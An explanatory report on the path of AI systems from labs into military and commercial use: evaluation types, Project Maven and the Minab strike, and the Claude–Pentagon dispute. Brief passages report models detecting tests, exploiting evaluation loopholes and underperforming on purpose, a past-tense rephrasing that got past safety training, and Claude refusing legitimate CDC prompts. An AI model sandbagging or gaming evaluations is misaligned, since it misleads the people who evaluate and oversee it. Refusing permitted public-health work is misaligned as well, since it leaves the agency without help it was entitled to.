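# How AI systems move from research and consumer products into military and commercial operations

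## The steps and tests between the laboratory and live use

Armed forces, hospitals, weather services and software companies now run AI systems that began as research projects or consumer products. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery, relies on image-recognition methods developed in university and company laboratories. Doctors dictate notes to speech-recognition models that were not designed for clinics. Moving a system into operations changes who depends on its output and the consequences of a mistake. It also involves new organisations, each with its own tests and its own grounds for stopping the deployment.

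The developer is the organisation that trains an AI model. The deployer, such as an army or a hospital, uses the model in its own operations. Often a separate firm, the integrator, builds the developer's model into a product for the deployer, as the data-analysis company Palantir does for the Pentagon. One organisation can fill more than one role. For example, a weather service that trains and uses its own forecasting model is both developer and deployer.

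Some models do a single job, such as marking vehicles in video. Others, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that they or their customers can adapt them to many tasks.

### From training to live use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, divides the life of a foundation model into six stages, from data collection to updates after release. A large organisation that buys the model usually adds its own security approval and acceptance procedure.

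Developers first gather training data, largely from the internet, and filter it. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on narrower material or rewards it for good outputs, testing it between rounds until the results meet the developer's specifications. Only the developer can stop the process at this point, and outsiders see little of it.

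Before release, the developer tests what the finished model can do and how dangerous it is. Several companies have written down in advance which results would make them stop. In the frameworks in force at the end of 2025, OpenAI committed to halting further development of a model with "Critical" dangerous capabilities until its safeguards met a matching standard. Meta committed to not releasing a model that it rated "High" and to stopping work on one that it rated "Critical". Each company decides for itself whether a risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for anyone else to validate that decision before release, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of these voluntary practices into law.

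Developers release models in two main ways, which leave them with very different powers. A company may keep the model on computers it controls and let customers send requests to it. It can then admit a few users first, watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. Or it may publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot monitor it.

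An integrator then turns the model into a working system. It connects the model to databases, adds filters and a user interface, and may give it software tools to act over many steps, making it an agent. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. The integrator may also train the model further on specialised material, such as X-ray images, or compress it to fit smaller hardware. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires military testers to consider the effects of compression, because the delivered product may no longer behave like the model the developer tested. An integrator can refuse or delay delivery, but it has a financial incentive to deliver.

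Next, the system needs permission to connect to the network where it will be used. US federal agencies require an "authority to operate" before a system runs on their networks, and a designated official decides whether to grant it. Approval is hardest to get for classified networks, which carry secret government material and have no connection to the public internet.

The deployer still has to decide whether the system does the job. In the US military, operational test agencies test it, and the official in charge of the purchase, called the milestone decision authority, decides whether the programme goes ahead. In a hospital or software firm, management decides, subject to legal requirements. One cautious method is parallel running, in which the organisation operates the new system alongside the old one and compares the results before relying on the new one.

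Once a system is in live use, the deployer can switch it off, and a developer that hosts the model can cut off access. Much of this software is decision support, meaning it informs or recommends while a person formally decides. That person can reject individual outputs, but users tend to trust them without enough scrutiny, a habit known as automation bias.

The model also keeps changing as developers fine-tune it again, connect it to new data or replace it. A deployer can keep an older version only if its contract allows this or it has its own copy of the model. The Department of Defense office in charge of testing during development calls fixed configurations "a thing of the past" in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* and argues for tests that continue after fielding. As of May 2026, the office had no formally approved policy for testing AI and referred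 its testers to a guidebook and emerging guidance.

### Four tests and the questions behind them

People speak of a model as "tested" when they may mean any of four procedures.

| Test | Question | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Can the model do set tasks with known answers? | Developers and outside researchers |
| Safety evaluation | Can the model do harm or misbehave? | The developer, or a body working with it, before release |
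| Security approval | Is the network protected? | The deployer's security officials |
| Operational test | Does the whole system work for these users, here? | The deployer or a separate test agency |

A high benchmark score is weak evidence of how a model will behave. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

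Safety evaluations test such things as whether a model would help a novice build a weapon or break into a computer. They don't test how well it does the customer's task, so a model may pass all of them and still misread a radar image or leave a drug out of a patient's notes.

Security approval is the easiest of the four to mistake for a broader approval, because it often comes last before the system goes live and carries an official signature. It protects the data and the network, but a model that invents facts will do so just as often on a secure network. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), lists security as one item under "systems integration", alongside reliability and compatibility. It has separate headings for tests of the model by itself, tests of how well the system helps people to decide,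 and operational testing, in which the system has to perform representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires cybersecurity tests during the operational phase to include representative users and an environment like that of real operations. The tests may cover the system's administrators, help desk and training, as well as its hardware and software. A review of the design alone could miss a setting that an administrator has left insecure.

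The operational test comes closest to measuring what a deployer cares about, and other test results are a weak substitute. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of a component, or even of a complete system, may not correlate directly with performance in operations. One reason is that people work with the system. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which a model's accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict how well a person and the model performed together. But even success in an operational test with trained analysts at one headquarters is weak evidence of how tired analysts would perform at another, and it does not rule out misuse by a malicious user.

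### A detector that is right 95% of the time

An example with invented figures shows the difference between a test score and a useful system. Suppose a model scans images for one type of vehicle. In the developer's tests, it flags 95% of the targets and leaves 95% of other objects unflagged. The deployer then runs it on 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets.

The model flags 95 of the 100 targets. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 other objects, which makes 495 false alarms. Of the 590 alarms in all, only 95 are correct, or about 16%. The same sum in probabilities, following Bayes' rule, is:

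P(target, given an alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0095 / 0.059 ≈ 0.16

The developer's 95% figure still holds, since the model classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly. But most of its alarms are false because targets are rare, and 5% of the 9,900 non-targets is far more than 95% of the 100 targets. Overall accuracy is a poor guide in such cases. A program that never raised an alarm would classify 9,900 objects correctly and find no targets. If half the objects in the developer's test had been targets, 95% of the alarms in that test would have been correct, and a buyer might well have expected the same in the field. For even half the alarms to be correct when one object in a hundred is a target, the model would have to raise no alarm on about 99% of non-targets.

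Human reviewers can correct much of this. If the analysts who check the alarms reject nine in ten of the false ones and keep every true one, about 145 alarms remain, and about two-thirds of those are correct. If the analysts are hurried and approve nearly everything, the share of correct alarms stays close to 16%. The model is the same in both cases, so a deployer cannot predict from its test score which result to expect, and the operational test has to include the analysts.

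The two 95% figures were measured on particular data, and the data may change in use. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use. Examples include snow where the training images had sand, a new camera, or patients older than those in the original study. The move from a test set full of targets to a landscape with very few is one kind of shift. Other kinds lower the model's accuracy. If both rates drop from 95% to 85%, the model flags 85 targets and 1,485 other objects, and about 5% of its 1,570 alarms are correct. The deployer then has more than two and a half times as many alarms to check, and the model misses 15 targets instead of 5.

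The Pentagon has a procedure for catching this before live use. Under the Department of Defense's manual of December 2024, a programme keeps four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and tune its settings on the second. Developers and testers share the third and use it to measure the trained model's performance. The fourth is an independent test set that has no examples in common with the others and that testers withhold from developers. It has to represent real operations and include new kinds of example, which the manual calls "out-of-distribution samples", so that testers can see how the model performs when conditions change. It is also supposed to grow over time.

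Such a procedure has two limits. Engineers can test a conventional machine at a number of points and estimate its behaviour in between, but the Pentagon's developmental test office warns that no underlying theory supports such estimates for machine-learning systems, in which small changes in input often produce chaotic changes in output. The second limit is that the December 2024 manual does not apply to generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images, or to reinforcement learning. The department planned to extend the manual to both once test procedures for them had matured. The department's most detailed rules for operational tests of AI therefore left out chatbots just before it began to buy them in quantity.

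### How far pre-release tests predict real use

Bengio and colleagues write that, for foundation models, "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". They call this the evaluation gap and attribute it to three weaknesses.

Many benchmarks do not measure the abilities they are named for. A model may answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using a shortcut, and some models have seen the test questions during training, so their high scores partly reflect memory. Most developers do not track or disclose this contamination.

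Systems that score well on tests can also perform poorly in use. In one medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. A coding agent wrote working code, but people had to do considerable work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

Finally, testers cannot foresee every way a general-purpose system may fail. Researchers got past the safety training of some models simply by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Failing to find a danger is therefore weak evidence that it is absent, particularly when the testers had little time or limited access to the model.

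Benchmarks tend to overstate how useful a system will be, while safety evaluations may understate how dangerous it is. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and that in experiments some have performed below their ability when tested. They add that models may not behave the same way in the real world, so this evidence is less secure than the medical and software findings. A release test can also miss an ability because many recent models do better when the operator lets them compute for longer, and a customer may allow more computation than the testers did.

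Their evidence ends in December 2025, and models have improved much since then. Better models alone probably would not close the gap, because a higher score on the same benchmark still would not reflect the deployer's data or staff.

### Developers relax their limits on military use

Apart from tests, a developer can prohibit a use in its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with its model. It can also train the model to decline certain requests, which is called refusal. For several years, rules on use kept some of the best-known AI companies out of much military work, at least on paper. Three of them relaxed their rules within about thirteen months.

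OpenAI's terms explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the words. Meta had barred military uses of Llama, its family of open-weight models, but announced in November 2024 that it would make the models available to US national security agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped its own ban on surveillance and technologies whose main purpose is to injure people.

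In July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, according to documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit and described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies were to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Under the terms, the Pentagon may also give the companies benchmark data for military uses, and their models are expected to be refined repeatedly for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

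An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the company's signed agreement still rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and making high-stakes automated decisions. How these limits are checked is not public. The government released a copy of OpenAI's amended contract of February 2026, but officials blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight".

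## Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon had been buying commercial AI for eight years when it made its July 2025 agreements with OpenAI and the other developers. It started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply image recognition to video from its drones. The project led to the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that US forces used to help strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war in Iran.

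Project Maven is the wider programme, which includes the models that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the software that shows those models' results on a map with other intelligence and lets staff use them to plan a strike. An accuracy figure for an image model therefore does not measure the accuracy of the whole platform.

### From drone video to a targeting platform

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted software to review the footage first. A colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever one kind of object appeared. The demonstration was crude, but it impressed Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, who approved the project.

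Most of what the public knows about these years comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who drew on hundreds of interviews. The project's budget is secret. Kraus (2026) reviews the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* and raises the possibility that Manson's sources gave her a curated view.

Work wanted the algorithms in real use by the end of 2017, and the team met his deadline in Somalia, where the first operational test in effect took place on a live mission. The special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later got some value from it with a contractor's help, and during one live raid an algorithm marked a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. More than half of the software's detections were still wrong.

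Google was one of the early suppliers. Its employees protested when they learned of the work in 2018, and the company decided not to renew its contract. But its algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. They stayed in use after Google left, and a second company maintained them for the Maven team until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

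Palantir had supplied data-management software to US forces in Afghanistan since 2011. In 2018 Cukor asked several organisations, including Palantir, to build a common display for Maven's video and detections, and Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. At Fort Liberty in North Carolina that summer, a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

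After Russia invaded Ukraine, the corps used the system in a real war. By May 2022 the corps was frequently passing the Ukrainians "points of interest", the official euphemism for possible targets. Kraus reports 70 on some days and a daily record of 267.

The military was using Maven before the Pentagon formalised the programme. In 2022 the Pentagon divided most of Maven between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, and the CDAO. The geospatial agency's part became a "programme of record", an approved acquisition programme with its own budget line, in 2023, but the Maven Smart System did not. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir for the Maven Smart System, worth up to $480 million. A year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion.

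On 9 March 2026, nine days after the war in Iran began, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), he wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every regional and functional command in the US military had the system by then.

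Feinberg also moved oversight of the platform from the geospatial agency to the CDAO. An Army colonel, Molly Solsbury, now runs it there as programme director, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director in fresh push*. The under secretary for research and engineering became responsible for its security approval. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline, but the system has kept spreading. An agreement of 1 October opened it to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves. Previously, only certain commands could use it, and only on a secret network. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, adds that about 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer.

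### From data feed to strike

The version at Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. They include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Staff had previously consulted separate systems for these, and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. The Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, pieced together the present process from Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir documents and Manson's reporting. For a target that the software finds in an image, it runs as follows:

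1. The platform combines the feeds on one map, together with the positions of friendly forces.
2. Computer-vision models search images and video and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. A person checks the label and, with a few clicks, moves the detection into a targeting workflow.
4. A recommendation algorithm ranks the weapons and aircraft that could strike, using such limits as distance, fuel and time to reach the target.
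5. The user picks an option, the chain of command approves it, and the order goes out.
6. Drones or satellites observe the result, and analysts record the damage.

In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, publicly demonstrated the sequence and said it had previously taken eight or nine systems. In September he told a conference that the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

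Many targets never pass through the second step. Before a war, intelligence staff compile a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of places, such as schools, that forces must not strike. Specialists match targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders for particular units. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes these stages, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist. Maven takes in the military's databases as well as live video, so a building can reach a strike list because of something an analyst wrote about it years ago, regardless of how well the image recognition works.

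People formally make the decision in both cases. Pentagon policy requires a human to select every target, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March 2026 that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. The platform is decision support as defined earlier, and its safety depends on what those people check.

### Language models make the system faster still

Maven uses computer-vision models to find objects and large language models to let staff query the data in plain English. Palantir connects the language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. The language model used has been Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon moved to drop in 2026 after a dispute over contract terms.

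One tool analyses documents that users upload, another gives assistants access to the organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build small functions without writing code. Language models also help with the slow administrative work of deciding which intelligence the United States may share with an ally. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that the models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and look for patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

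Joshi describes a smaller role for Claude, which he says helps coordinate the other parts of the system but does not directly recommend targets. *Defense One* calls it an add-on, since the functions that fuse data and assess damage predate language models. The two accounts may be compatible, because a model that summarises a thousand detections for a planner can influence what the planner looks at next without recommending anything.

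Manson told GZERO Media (2026) in an interview that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. An anonymous official at the geospatial agency also told her of a fivefold gain in speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. There is no public description of how either figure was measured or of what "processing" a target includes.

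### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known evidence for the system's productivity comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people had matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with more than 2,000 staff. Many people regard the earlier cell as the most efficient in US military history. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of the platform's productivity, and a 2026 CSET study repeats it, citing Probasco, so the three publications provide only one piece of evidence.

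Probasco set out to explain how the Army managed the system's development. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched a development exercise in June 2023. She wrote that details of the system and its use were not appropriate to publish. The comparison has no reference and no definition of "performance" that would allow another researcher to repeat it.

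The exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, resembled operational tests in several ways. Real soldiers used the software to find, prioritise and attack targets, first in simulation and eventually with live rounds. Development ran in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, so developers could fix a fault found in one exercise before the next. When shifting weather made an algorithm perform worse, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. At other times, they switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped.

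These are good signs about the users, who had learned when to distrust the software. But the unit that ran the exercises was also helping to build the product. At least 21 companies took part, some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers, and a contractor, the MORSE Corporation, handled continuous testing. The count of 20 people in the cell may leave out these engineers. The soldiers also fired at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war against an enemy who moved and hid, with civilians nearby.

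Even so, the software probably does save a lot of labour. Cukor said in a 2026 interview that before such software his colleagues spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. It is reasonable to believe, without a controlled experiment, that one map is quicker to use than eight systems and a pile of printouts. But the labour saved does not show how many of the resulting decisions were correct.

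CSIS claims more than the evidence supports on this point. Its analysts write that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because users can direct the software and validate its labels. A validation step makes careful review possible, but it doesn't show that reviewers are careful when working quickly. CSIS cites no measurement of errors before and after the system was introduced. A fair test would run the old and new processes in parallel on the same possible targets, including some that were not legitimate, and count the wrong decisions in each. The 18th Airborne Corps may have such data, but the published comparison covers staff numbers and an undefined level of performance.

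### How accurate the algorithms are

Few accuracy figures are public, and they are mostly old. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that in tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. If the two figures measure the same thing, the software made two and a half times as many mistakes. Its training images were largely of deserts, and it was less accurate elsewhere.

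*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, describes a starker example of distribution shift. Models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Retraining was laborious because a single algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images.

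It is unclear exactly what "success rate" means in these reports. It could be the share of real targets that a model finds or the share of its detections that are correct, and the two were far apart in the earlier example of the vehicle detector. The Somalia figure, with more than half of the detections wrong, measures the second, but the others could measure either. None of the figures describes the models of 2026, which have had years of further training, so they are better evidence of how much performance varies from place to place than of how good the models are today.

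A detector that is less accurate than an analyst can still be useful. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. If analysts had time to review a tenth of the images and found 84% of the targets in them, they would find about 8% of all the targets. A model that scanned every image and found 60% of the targets would be far more useful, provided that somebody could sort out its false alarms. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, similarly says that algorithms can outdo people in scale but not necessarily in accuracy, and that they are reliable only in conditions like those of their training.

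### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Defence officials reported more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours, so the pace slowed after the first day. Both figures count the places US forces hit, but don't show how many were what the planners believed them to be.

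On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound.

United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They also concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the building it attacked was a military target.

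The Pentagon has not published its own investigation, which began in March. Public information about it comes from officials with direct involvement who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose article also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The officials described an accumulation of smaller failures.

The oldest problem was in the data. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, The New York Times had reported earlier that targeting staff relied on imagery about seven years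 old in which the school did not appear. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, and only the full report is likely to explain the discrepancy.

Staff then loaded the site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. The administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise the list. With Maven, planners did in several minutes much of the work that had taken staff hours in past conflicts. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had been routine in recent years. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the units that did them, and CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one.

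The officials' main allegation about AI is that some CENTCOM personnel relied on it too much. They expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people who know the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often form beliefs about them that don't match the contract.

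The officials trace the error to an outdated record, not to a model that mistook a school for a barracks. Their account leaves unclear how far the software, rather than the staff, was responsible for putting the site on the first-day list. *Defense One* argued in the spring that Maven had let targeting move faster than people could verify it, but the magazine inferred this from the error itself. The officials' later account is consistent with that reading, although a slow process could also have missed a school wrongly listed as a base.

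Anyone deploying such a system can learn most from the misunderstanding over who checked the data. The integrator considered outdated intelligence the customer's responsibility, while some of the customer's staff thought the product would catch it. A test in which real users worked through a target list with planted outdated entries might have revealed this misunderstanding, but an accuracy score for the vision models could not have.

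The evidence may improve when the Pentagon releases its report. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, although officials had described it as nearly complete for months. The House and Senate have both drafted provisions to compel the report's release.

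### Does human review keep pace?

Supporters of Maven believe that faster and better-informed targeting will kill fewer people by mistake. They usually cite the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians and did not involve Maven. One member of the Maven team claimed that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Another told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human." He had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011 and said an algorithm would never have taken that shot.

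On the published figures, the detector is right 60% of the time and an analyst 84%, at least on the objects in that test. No one can establish what an algorithm would have done in Kabul. The more modest argument that software could catch some human mistakes is harder to dismiss. People who watch screens for 16 hours get tired and miss things, as Stanley pointed out in his demonstration, and some mistakes happen because one part of an organisation doesn't know what another part knows, as happened at Minab. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies, but there is no public count of how many they caught or missed. Such a check could work well against outdated records if it had access to recent imagery and to notes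 like the one from 2019.

The opposing argument is that the volume of decisions leaves too little time to check them. Manson reports that one officer approved the algorithm's suggestions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." She told GZERO Media that as the process speeds up, the ability to cross-check is eroding, even though commanders still make the final decision. According to Probasco, Army leaders hoped that units could make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting both the targets they chose and those they dismissed. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, or 36 seconds each if two people had to look at every target. That may be plenty for a tank in open desert, but for a walled building in a town it would hardly be enough to open the file and look for a newer photograph.

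Volume also raises the number of mistakes when accuracy stays the same:

expected wrongful strikes = number of strikes × share of strikes that are wrong

Hypothetically, if one strike in 100 is wrong, 100 strikes produce one error and 1,000 produce ten. A force that strikes ten times as many targets must cut its error rate to a tenth to do no more harm than before. Supporters could reply that a war may end sooner if its opening attack is overwhelming, or that some targets would otherwise be attacked with less precise weapons. Both are possible, but neither concerns the quality of review.

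The two sides disagree mainly about what commanders do with the time the software saves staff on collecting data. A commander can use it to check each target more thoroughly, in which case the supporters are probably right, or to strike more targets. In the days before 28 February, according to the officials, the political demand was for more targets, sooner. Most of the civilian-harm specialists who might have used the extra time had lost their posts, and CENTCOM's civilian-harm team was down to one person. Palantir's software caused neither the demand nor the cuts, but the promised reduction in errors depended on people with the time and duty to look for them.

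## Claude on classified US military networks

When the Iran war began, the Maven Smart System used Claude as its language model. Anthropic also sells Claude to companies and the public for work such as writing and programming. The day before the war began, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use it for every lawful purpose. Much of what the public knows about how Claude reached the military and who tested it comes from the lawsuits that followed.

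### How Claude reached secret networks

Anthropic entered classified work through an integrator. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services that let US intelligence and defence agencies use Claude inside Palantir's platform, on Amazon servers approved for secret data. The Pentagon began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" that same year, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

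From March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers and supplied through its partners' platforms. The fullest public description is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful requests and sometimes intervenes, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the detection software only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything. Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts.

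The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed customers to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person's decision. Both prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

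Officials approved the company with these limits in place. A Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the government authorised Claude for use with unclassified and controlled unclassified data on cloud servers, and in July the CDAO signed its two-year agreement with Anthropic.

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the later appeals court opinion at length. Press reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify the operation as the Maduro raid and the contractor as Palantir. Neither company has publicly explained what Claude did in the raid. Anthropic has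 suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to the use.

The Pentagon also used Anthropic's models to support operations in Iran after its talks with the company collapsed, according to CNBC reporting summarised in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Public accounts of what Claude did there add little to the disputed descriptions of its role in Maven.

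### What the public record shows about testing

Before the Pentagon approved a new Claude model for operational use, its staff and outside cloud providers tested the model's security and evaluated its behaviour. They gave it prompts resembling real applications and compared its answers with those of people and with a baseline. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations and only responded to feedback and requests. This account rests on evidence that Anthropic gave to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and that the government did not rebut.

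The military therefore did not rely only on the developer's word, but the record describes how the models were evaluated without giving the results. The Pentagon has not published the prompts, the scores or the standard a model had to meet, so outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluations included anything like planning a raid. No public report describes an operational test in which officers used Claude within Palantir's software under realistic time pressure. The department's detailed manual for testing AI did not cover generative models.

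Anthropic told the court that it had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance. This is some evidence that the model was useful, but weaker evidence that it was accurate, because people may be pleased with a fluent answer they have not checked.

One known problem occurred in 2025, when the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the civilian US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Testing the model on the agency's own questions beforehand would probably have exposed the problem. Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly as a reason to distrust Claude in combat, although it involved neither Claude Gov nor the military.

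### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial chatbots. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

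The clause prevents a developer from using its usage policy to prohibit something that the law permits. The law becomes the only limit, and the government's own lawyers are usually the first to interpret it.

From December until early March, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei explained which safeguards he wanted and why, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

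Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Invoking the act would have implied that Claude was essential to national security, even though the designation would have marked it as a danger.

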